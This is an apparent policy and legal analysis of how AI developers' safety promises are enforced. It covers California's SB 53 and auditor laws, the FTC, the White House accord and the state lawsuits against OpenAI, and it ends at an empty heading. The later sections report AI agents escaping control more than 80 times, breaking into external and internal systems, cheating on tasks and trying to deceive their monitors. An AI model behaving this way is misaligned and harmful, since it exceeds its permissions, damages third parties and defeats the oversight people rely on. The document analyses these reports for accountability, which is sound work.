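In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write rules for independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems against laws and standards. The rules will cover the organizations' qualifications and independence. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors and bans unregistered auditors from doing the audits the law covers. From 2029, registered auditors must also meet independence requirements and keep their records for at least ten years.

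The California governor's office called the state's new standards for independent AI audits the first in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Mondaq's review counts California third, alongside Connecticut and Virginia, and does not include Illinois's SB 315 in that group.

The two laws mainly regulate the auditors. The November report recommends, among other changes, requiring frontier developers to undergo independent verification. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom ordered state agencies in September to speed up work on both laws. Even so, California could have a register of qualified auditors before any frontier developer has to hire one.

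The companies have pledged to let evaluators work inside them. An evaluator who is there every day can watch decisions being made and may notice, before a model is released, that a test is ending early. The developer can still limit which meetings she attends, which systems she opens and what she may publish. For example, thezvi judges that OpenAI's four outside groups have less access than Altman promised. An evaluator inside the company who lacks the authority to investigate anything she finds worrying falls short of AAL-3, however long she stays.

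| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who licenses the checker | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company that wants an audit | That company | The state, through its rules and register | Signed; auditors' main duties start in 2029 |
| California's November recommendations | Possibly the state | The developer, with a surcharge on the auditor's fee | The state, which could also revoke a licence | Not yet law |
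| Evaluators inside the company | The developer | Left to the developer and the evaluator | Nobody | OpenAI has agreements with four groups |

The White House accord also leaves the choice of auditor to the developer.

Only the November recommendations come close to the Gujarat system. CalMatters reports that one is for California to consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors. Another is to use the surcharge to fund a public computing service. The developer would still pay the auditor's fee, so there would be no common fund for auditors. But if the state fixed the fee and chose the auditor, Arden could not offer more money for a more favorable report.

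A developer can influence even an auditor who takes no fee, because the auditor depends on the developer for access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers in order to keep working with them. A state could remove most of that pressure by assigning auditors and guaranteeing their access.

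### Whistleblowers

Employees can point an auditor to the relevant records among thousands. They may know that a manager shortened a test, that a damaging result never reached the board, or that a second set of records exists. They usually know only part of what happened, and they may be mistaken or have a grievance, so investigators need documents to confirm what they report. The developer can restrict sensitive information to a few people, which leaves fewer potential witnesses and makes it easier to guess who reported a problem.

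SB 53 protects California employees who assess or manage risk. As Kodama and Chen explain, a developer may not retaliate when such an employee reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not reports to journalists. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation.

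*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify for the law's whistleblower protections. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects them when they report something they reasonably believe to be illegal. A software engineer who sees a danger that breaks no law therefore has less protection than a member of the risk team who sees the same danger.

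The wording of a company's framework affects how safely that engineer can speak up. Under SB 53, she can report a breach of the framework as a violation of state law. If Arden promised twenty days of outside testing and allowed eight, she has good reason to believe the company broke the law. If it promised "appropriate" testing, Arden's lawyers could more easily argue that she merely disagreed with a business decision.

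Since August 2026, workers whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Signatories of the Code also promise to remind workers every year of the company's whistleblower policy.

CalMatters reports that California's November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees. This would matter at Arden, where the people who know exactly how long the outside testing lasted are the contractors who did it.

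## Holding a developer to its own published promises

If one of those contractors tells California's attorney general that Arden's outside testing lasted eight days instead of the promised twenty, the attorney general can act only if a law requires Arden to keep its promise. SB 53 requires this of large developers. Federal law has no such rule, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company whose public statements, including safety promises, mislead consumers.

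### The wording of SB 53

The main provisions are in section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code.

| Subject | Wording | Who must obey it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | The developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one | Large developers |
| Changes to the framework | After a "material modification", the developer must publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days" | Large developers |
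| Statements about risk | No "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk | All frontier developers |
| Statements about compliance | The same ban, for statements about "its implementation of, or compliance with," its framework | Large developers |
| Exception to both bans | A statement "made in good faith" that was "reasonable under the circumstances" | Any developer can rely on it |

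The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the use of models inside the company. Arden could cover outside assessment with one sentence, "We use outside testers where appropriate."

An earlier draft of SB 53 required developers to describe their safety protocols "in specific detail" and to report how much time outside testers had with a model before its release, according to a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By September, legislators had removed both requirements, and the bill contained the words "comply with", which do not appear in the July analysis. These changes made the duty to keep a promise more explicit while allowing developers to promise less. The committee's September analysis,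 also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)*, lists the good-faith exception among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

The exception covers only statements, and section 22757.12 has no similar excuse for a developer that breaks its framework. If Arden's lawyers honestly and reasonably believed that Saturdays counted as working days, the attorney general could not punish Arden for announcing that it had complied, but she could still seek a penalty for the missing days. A statement must be both honest and reasonable to qualify, which excludes an honest but careless statement and a defensible one that the company privately knew to be wrong.

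The rule on changes does not specify when a change takes effect. Arden could shorten its testing period from twenty days to eight on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. It would argue that it had followed the framework as modified. The attorney general would answer that the published figure was still twenty days when the model was released. Her reading fits the purpose of a law about published promises, but the law could have avoided the dispute by providing that changes take effect on publication. The section also does not require anyone to approve a change, and it sets no standard for how convincing the justification must be.

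### New York's version

Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the amended RAISE Act applies to frontier developers that make their models available in New York, but not to companies that only build products on someone else's model. As in California, all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a transparency report by the time they release a model.

The main difference for published promises is that New York requires more detailed frameworks, as Kodama and Chen note. The new office in the Department of Financial Services has the power to write rules and could use it to settle how much detail is enough. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, so the office will have less help finding out whether developers keep their promises.

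New York's requirement for detail could also strengthen California's law. If Arden writes a single framework for both states and includes a twenty-day testing period to satisfy New York, California can penalize Arden for cutting the period short. Arden could avoid this by publishing a separate, less detailed framework for California, though customers and reporters could compare the two.

### Why a developer might promise less

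If a law penalizes broken promises but doesn't set a minimum for what developers must promise, it rewards them for promising little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, has described SB 53 as requiring little more than that a company choose a voluntary plan and be honest about it.

Even a developer that means to behave well has a reason to make vague promises. Suppose Arden intends to give its testers twenty days every time but sees a 10% chance of having to cut a test short. If the state catches every breach and imposes SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, promising twenty days costs Arden an expected $100,000 per release. Promising "appropriate" testing costs it almost nothing. Arden might still choose the precise wording, because $100,000 is not much to spend on keeping its customers' trust. If the maximum penalty were $50 million, the expected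 cost would be $5 million, and Arden's lawyers would argue much harder for "appropriate". Higher penalties can therefore make promises vaguer, unless the law also sets a minimum level of detail.

The record so far doesn't show how strong this incentive is. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons. Some pressures work in the opposite direction. Companies that sign the EU's Code must define measurable levels of risk, and large customers may ask for specific commitments before they buy.

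The ban on false statements could also discourage companies from discussing danger. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that companies are safer saying nothing in interviews and blog posts than saying something a court might later consider misleading. Large developers cannot stay completely silent, because they have to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The good-faith exception also protects honest and reasonable opinions. Company heads still discuss danger publicly, as Amodei did in September 2026 when he warned that AI could endanger humanity as a whole. But a general warning carries much less legal risk than a statement about what the company's own newest model can do, and regulators need statements about specific models more.

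A legislature could require precision without deciding how strict a company must be. For example, it could make every large developer state the minimum number of days it gives outside testers, and let each company choose the number. Arden could choose zero, but it would have to publish that number where its customers, employees and rivals could see it.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was the first public accusation under SB 53, about six weeks after the law took effect. When OpenAI released the coding model in early February 2026, Altman said it was the company's first to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was treating it as capable enough to help cause significant harm through cyberattacks.

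The disputed clause in OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project read the clause as applying to any model with the High rating. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release and had therefore broken a promise that SB 53 makes binding.

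OpenAI read the clause as having a second condition. In the safety report that accompanied the model, it wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify the company's intent. A spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it complied with SB 53.

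On this reading, OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The spokesperson said the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was still developing better tests.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he had read the documents and the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode had co-sponsored SB 53 under its earlier name, Encode Justice, so he was not neutral. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release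 if they were unclear.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December there was no public sign that the state had acted on the complaint or that any court had considered it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the state investigated and found nothing or never investigated at all.

### Four ways to read a disputed promise

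A judge could start with the ordinary meaning of the words, as a reasonable reader who knew the field would understand them. This would probably favour the Midas Project, because if the framework had plainly required long-range autonomy as well, OpenAI would not have needed to clarify it in a separate report. A developer that expects judges to read its promises this way has to write what it means, and its employees and rivals can rely on the text. But judges may misread technical language. Diver's experiment with hypothetical cases could help, because the court could hear how engineers at several developers had understood the clause before they knew which model the case concerned.

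Alternatively, the judge could resolve any ambiguity against the company that wrote the text. American courts often do this with insurance policies, because the insurer chose the wording and the customer could not change it. OpenAI wrote its framework alone and has said that the clause is ambiguous, so it would lose under this approach. Developers would have a strong reason to remove ambiguous phrases from their frameworks, though the easiest way to do that is to delete the promise. A court might hesitate to take this approach because SB 53 penalizes breaches, and courts tend to give punitive laws a narrow reading.

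Deference would help OpenAI most, because the judge would ask only whether the company's reading was reasonable and honestly held when it released the model. OpenAI could point to its published report and the advisory group's review, but the best evidence would be older documents. Minutes from 2025 that mention the autonomy condition would support OpenAI, but if the condition first appeared after the model had reached High, it would look like an excuse. Deference spares careful companies from penalties for honest mistakes and encourages them to keep records. It also rewards vague drafting, because a vaguer clause has more reasonable readings. California's legislators wrote this kind of deference into the rule on false statements but not into the duty to follow the framework. A court could therefore find that OpenAI broke its framework and still excuse its statement that it had complied.

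Finally, the law could require a developer to clarify any ambiguity in its published commitments before it releases a model. OpenAI published its reading together with GPT-5.3-Codex, so it would have broken this rule even if its reading was correct. The rule would bring disputes forward to a time when it is easier to change course, and would give rivals and regulators a chance to object. By itself, though, it would allow a company to publish a convenient clarification the evening before a launch. It also would not resolve ambiguities that nobody notices until after the release.

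A drafter could combine two of these rules, so that doubt about what a promise means would count against the developer unless it had published its interpretation at least thirty days before the release. OpenAI would have lost the February dispute under that rule, but it could have protected itself by adding a sentence to its framework in early January. A company that discovered the unclear wording in the week of a launch could either delay the release or apply the safeguards.

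None of these rules can determine whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. No definitive test exists, so whichever side had to prove its case would probably fail. Under OpenAI's reading, that would be the state, which would have to prove that the model was autonomous. A clause that depends on something nobody can measure well should therefore specify who has to prove it. For instance, OpenAI's framework could have required the company to apply the safeguards unless named tests ruled out long-range autonomy.

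### A dispute over which framework counts

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of another breach, this time over its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article that relays Fortune's reporting, says the framework commits OpenAI to assessing every new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to assign each risk a level from one to three, which determines the safeguards.

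The Midas Project said it could find no such levels for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July, or for GPT-6 Astra in September. The central complaint in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, is that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. OpenAI disputed this, saying it had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. According to the Midas Project, however, the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

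This accusation is easier to check than the one in February, since anyone can search a published report for four headings and four numbers. The dispute is about which document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. If it is the May document, OpenAI's position is weak, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it carries out under its framework, and OpenAI either assigned the levels and left them out of its reports or never assigned them. If only the Preparedness Framework counts, the missing levels may not break any promise that California can enforce.

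A judge who resolved ambiguity against the drafter would hold OpenAI to both documents. Legislators could prevent this ambiguity by requiring each developer to list on its website every document that is part of its framework.

### Deception under federal law

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices by most companies, including AI developers too small for SB 53 to cover. It does not mention safety frameworks. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC set out its approach in a policy statement appended to its 1984 decision in Cliffdale Associates, which TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) cites.

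The case has to begin with something the company communicated or left out. A sentence on Arden's website such as "Outside testers get twenty working days with every model" would qualify. If Arden advertises its outside testing without mentioning that the testers could not access half of the model's functions, that omission may make the advertisement misleading even though every word is true.

The FTC then has to show that the claim was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It doesn't have to prove that Arden meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer believed the claim. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a company can make it sincerely and later change its mind. But if Arden leaves the sentence on its website after it starts cutting tests short, it is making a false claim about its present practice. Very vague praise usually falls outside the law,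 because reasonable customers don't take it as a statement of fact. They would take "twenty working days" as one, but probably not "world-class safety".

The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC normally presumes that express claims are material. A hospital that connects Arden's model to its patient records would care how long outsiders had tested it, but a student who wants help with an essay might not, and Arden could use that difference to challenge the presumption. The materiality requirement fits catastrophic risks awkwardly because most of the people a dangerous model could hurt never bought anything from its developer.

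SB 53 applies even when no consumer is involved, which makes it better suited to such risks. However, it fully excuses a developer whose false statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which Section 5 does not.

On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI and deception. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* explains that the statement is mainly about companies that secretly steer their models' answers, for example towards an ideology. It would therefore add little to a case about skipped safety tests. But the FTC also uses it to confirm that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, and that implied claims and inadequate disclosures can mislead.

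### The White House accord

Trump called the White House accord "morally binding" (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has no legal force, but it is a set of public promises by six companies. The quotations in this table come from The Western Journal's reproduction of the text.

| What each company promised | What an investigator could check | What remains open |
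|---|---|---|
| "Robust internal controls" to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" | Whether it monitors its models at all | How good the controls must be |
| To "empower an internal team" that makes sure the controls work | Whether the team exists | What the team can overrule |
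| To work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" | Whether it has hired one | What the auditor can see, and whether anyone publishes her findings |
| To "designate an independent committee of the board" that oversees all this and ensures that the company fixes any problems | Whether the committee exists and receives reports | Who counts as independent, and how soon a problem must be fixed |

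The argument that the FTC can enforce such promises is older than the accord. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) made it about the first voluntary AI commitments, four days after the White House announced them in July 2023. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the same possibility in the accord. It thinks public commitments could let the government punish companies for breaking them, without needing a detailed law that might hold back innovation.

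The accord meets the first element of deception fairly easily. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* lists the people who signed, including Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Each company declared itself "committed to doing this". A company could reply that the accord was also described as a "statement of principles", and that customers would not take such a statement as a description of its current practice.

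It would be hard to show that a company had misled anyone about "robust" controls. A company with no monitoring would have made a false claim under any meaning of the word, but one with mediocre monitoring could produce its procedures, its staff list and an expert who considers its controls robust. Even a model breaking into someone's network would not prove the claim false, because the company promised controls intended to prevent this, and controls can fail. The Cato Institute describes the companies' responsibilities as "explicit and clear", yet it also asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are "robust", which the accord's text does not specify.

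The companies' early December promise to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month is much easier to enforce. If a company hired nobody but kept telling customers that it honoured the accord, the FTC could compare that claim with the company's contracts. The minimum internal standards due by 31 January could also make "robust" easier to enforce. If a company publishes its standards and then falls below them, the FTC would have a specific claim to test.

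Of the promises, the one about hacking is the most likely to matter to consumers. A business that lets an AI agent work on its own computers has an obvious interest in whether the developer can keep the agent from entering other systems. The accord's opening lines also tie the companies' responsibility to building "trust with customers and the public", which makes it harder for the companies to argue that the promises weren't meant for customers.

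Publishing the accord therefore gives the FTC a plausible case against a company that ignores one of the countable promises, but a poor one against a company with weak controls. FTC officials must also be willing to bring a case. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the president's AI task force, which negotiated the December deadlines with the companies. He might know exactly what they promised, but he might also be reluctant to discredit an agreement that the president signed. The Cato Institute worries instead that officials could punish developers with little justification, since nobody has defined the sanctions or said whether a clean audit protects a company.

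### The FTC inquiry and California's deception claim

The FTC was already investigating AI companies when they signed the accord. It confirmed on 30 September that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others since the summer over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. So the inquiry can't have begun as an attempt to enforce the accord, although the FTC could expand the inquiry to cover later promises.

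In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for information. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* quotes an FTC spokesperson as saying only that the demands concern potential consumer protection violations. The other details come from an unnamed source, who told Axios that the FTC wants marketing materials and documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and that it plans to question senior executives. The request for marketing materials suggests a deception case, because the FTC would need to compare what the companies told customers with what their safety teams knew.

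At the start of October, Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. The agency does not appear to have announced a finding or a lawsuit by early December.

California moved faster. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) states that California was investigating the Hugging Face attack and, more broadly, monitoring whether AI companies comply with its laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive because it had developed models that cheated on tasks and tried to deceive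 their monitors. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

The Associated Press report mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes a case built on older, more general laws that forbid "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices and allow the state to act against a public nuisance. Under those laws, Bonta does not have to identify a sentence in OpenAI's framework that the company violated. He also wants OpenAI to give up the profits from the practices he objects to, which could far exceed SB 53's penalties. But he has to persuade a judge that OpenAI's general assurances about safety were specific enough to be false.

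## Enforcing a general duty after something goes wrong

The general duties in Bonta's lawsuit come from California's public nuisance statute, which dates from 1872, and its ban on unfair business practices, which dates from the 1930s. People who suffer harm can also sue for negligence. An enforcer can use these laws when a developer has broken no specific rule, but has to prove different things under each.

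### What an enforcer has to prove

The table summarizes California law.

| | What the plaintiff must prove | Who can sue | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the victim a duty of care and broke it, and this caused damage | The victim | Compensation |
| Public nuisance | The developer caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | Public officials; a private person only after a special injury | Mainly measures to end the nuisance |
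| Unfair Competition Law | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | Public prosecutors; a private person who lost money or property because of the practice | An injunction and the return of money; civil penalties only when prosecutors sue |

In negligence, the hardest question is usually how much care was enough. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed it as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

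B < P · L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose Arden could spend $2 million on isolating its test computers, and this would cut the chance of a $50 million break-in from 10 percent to 2 percent. The precaution would prevent an expected $4 million in damage, so Arden was careless to skip it. But if Arden's experts persuade the jury that the chance was only 3 percent to begin with, the expected saving falls to $500,000 and Arden wins. Nobody has reliable figures for such probabilities, so much would depend on the experts.

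The carelessness must also have caused the harm. If Arden cut short its virology testing and its agents then broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could not base its case on the shortened testing. California courts also generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. A shop that lost sales because an AI agent had disabled its supplier's computers might have its claim rejected for the same reason.

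A nuisance claim requires harm to the public, but a break-in at one company mainly harms that company. The state can answer that everyone with an internet connection is exposed to the next break-in. OpenAI could reply that a risk of future attacks does not yet interfere with anyone's rights.

Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld much of a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products. OpenAI could cite the Oklahoma decision, but it doesn't bind California's courts, and the Hugging Face attack is more like fumes escaping from a factory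 than the sale of a product.

The Unfair Competition Law is the broadest of the three. Under its "unlawful" branch, a prosecutor can base a claim on a violation of almost any other law. California's computer crime statute, for instance, punishes people who knowingly enter a system without permission. A prosecutor who relied on it would have to persuade the court that a company can "knowingly" do something that none of its employees knew about. Under the "fraudulent" branch, the prosecutor need only show that a practice was likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. Courts disagree about what counts as "unfair", but many weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness.

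### California's complaint

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on ending public nuisances. No court has tested the complaint's allegations.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately left out safeguards that its released models have. He says that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

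Breaking an internal policy is not normally illegal in itself, but the policy can show what precautions the company's staff considered necessary. A gap between policy and practice would also support the claim that OpenAI misled people. If the policies are precise, the state could prove this part of its case without establishing how much security an AI laboratory should have.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The number helps the state argue that the July attack was foreseeable, but it may count an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page the same as a serious break-in. The more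 serious incidents in the complaint include access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the state, OpenAI answered subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information. A judge could settle much of this disagreement by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over, which is far easier than deciding whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

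Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the company would have to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also seeks the return of money or property, the surrender of profits, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation.

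OpenAI argues that other developers have the same problem. It also points to what it has done since July, including a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. California's rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using later improvements to prove earlier carelessness, because companies might otherwise avoid making them. OpenAI can still cite the improvements to argue that the court need not order more.

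### Florida's lawsuit and the other cases

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state relies on its own unfair-practices act and on public nuisance, as California later did, but the complaint concerns ChatGPT's effect on users. It alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although the chatbot had helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted children. Florida asks the court to make OpenAI comply with the act, stop the alleged practices in the state, and end the nuisance.

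Florida can point to deaths, while California's case rests largely on break-ins and the risk of worse ones. But Florida may find it harder to prove causation, because a person decided to carry out each shooting, whereas OpenAI's own agents did the damage in the Hugging Face attack.

American judges normally have to describe in reasonable detail what an injunction requires of the defendant, because one that only told OpenAI to obey the law would leave the company as uncertain as before. For example, a judge could order Arden to have a person review every security alert from its test computers within an hour. That injunction would turn a general duty into a specific rule for one company, and Arden would be in contempt of court if it broke the rule. If they won, both states would have to propose something similarly concrete.

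Neither state appeared to have a ruling on the merits by early December. Courts have made some procedural decisions in private lawsuits over ChatGPT. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI by the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself. The estate's law firm, Hagens Berman, quotes the judge as writing that federal courts frequently hear negligence questions about new technology. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent.

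In November, four advocacy groups took the Unfair Competition Law much further than Bonta had. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups argue that there is no reliable way to control these companies' models. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. As private plaintiffs, the groups must also show that they lost money or property because of the practices they challenge.

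### Industry practice as evidence

A judge deciding what reasonable care means will usually ask what other companies do. *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals decision, is the classic case showing that following common practice may not be enough. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a storm sank the barges. Radio stations had broadcast a warning, and other tugs had taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working receiver. The appeals court held the tugs' owner liable even though it found that only one company regularly supplied its tugs with radios. Learned Hand, who also wrote this opinion, explained that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

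OpenAI's defence that every major laboratory has the same problem could therefore be evidence either that the problem is very hard to solve or that the whole industry has been careless. The tugs' owner had an obvious precaution available, because radio receivers were cheap and worked. If the advocacy groups are right that nobody knows how to control these models, no comparable precaution exists, and a court would have to ask whether a careful developer would have run the test at all.

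Company frameworks and audits give judges far more evidence about industry practice than the tug owners left behind. The examples below again involve Arden.

| Evidence | How a plaintiff could use it | How Arden could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Arden's own framework | It promised twenty days of outside testing and allowed eight | It followed a detailed plan that it had written before the accident |
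| Rivals' frameworks | Four of five rivals allow twenty days | No rival allows more than eight |
| An audit | The auditor warned that agents could escape, and managers did nothing | An independent expert tested the barriers and found no weakness |
| Records of earlier escapes | Arden knew that another escape was likely | Arden looked for escapes and fixed the cause of each one |

American courts generally admit a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care but don't treat them as the legal duty itself, because doing so would discourage companies from writing rules. Arden's lawyers may still advise it to keep critical findings out of its files. They might also commission the most sensitive reviews themselves, because the law keeps many communications between lawyers and clients confidential.

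A published framework can also create a duty. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, someone who takes on protecting others and does it carelessly can be liable if the carelessness increases the danger or if people relied on the protection. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines this claim with product liability, ordinary negligence and unfair competition. A hospital that chose Arden's model because of its promised testing could also try a negligent undertaking claim.

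After an escape, a plaintiff would learn most from an audit that had covered Arden's internal tests. But Arden's managers would have learned from it too, so they could no longer say they hadn't known about the danger.

### Late, uncertain and selective

General duties can cover conduct that no drafter foresaw. The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, yet Bonta could sue over it without waiting for the legislature to amend the law.

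But he sued four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved, and the court may be ruling on test environments that no longer exist. A judge could grant an injunction before trial, but the state would first have to show that it is likely to win or that the danger is pressing.

People also judge precautions more harshly once they know an accident has happened. In an experiment published by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski in 1995, participants considered whether a city should have guarded against a flood. About three quarters of those deciding beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense, but a majority of those who knew it had happened found the city negligent for not taking precautions. A developer that took sensible risks could therefore lose in court after an accident, while one that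 took foolish risks might never be sued if no accident followed.

General duties also give developers little notice of what they must do. Bonta accuses OpenAI of lacking the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public", and another developer can't turn that phrase into a list of measures. A detailed judgment would help the whole industry. A settlement could also help if the parties published the measures OpenAI had agreed to, but it would bind only OpenAI.

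The attorney general also chooses whom to sue. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure, but Bonta's November suit names only OpenAI. He may have good reasons, such as the number of incidents or the company's alleged failure to answer questions. But under such broad laws, an official could also sue a company because it is unpopular or spare one because it is valuable. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Private plaintiffs can sue companies that officials leave alone, but they also choose which companies to sue.

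The lawsuit could make developers less willing to look for problems. OpenAI told the state about more than 80 losses of control, and Bonta cited the number when he announced the suit. A competitor with weaker monitoring might have found only five. Unless courts treat poor monitoring as carelessness in itself, that competitor could fare better in court because it detected fewer problems.

### A federal duty of care

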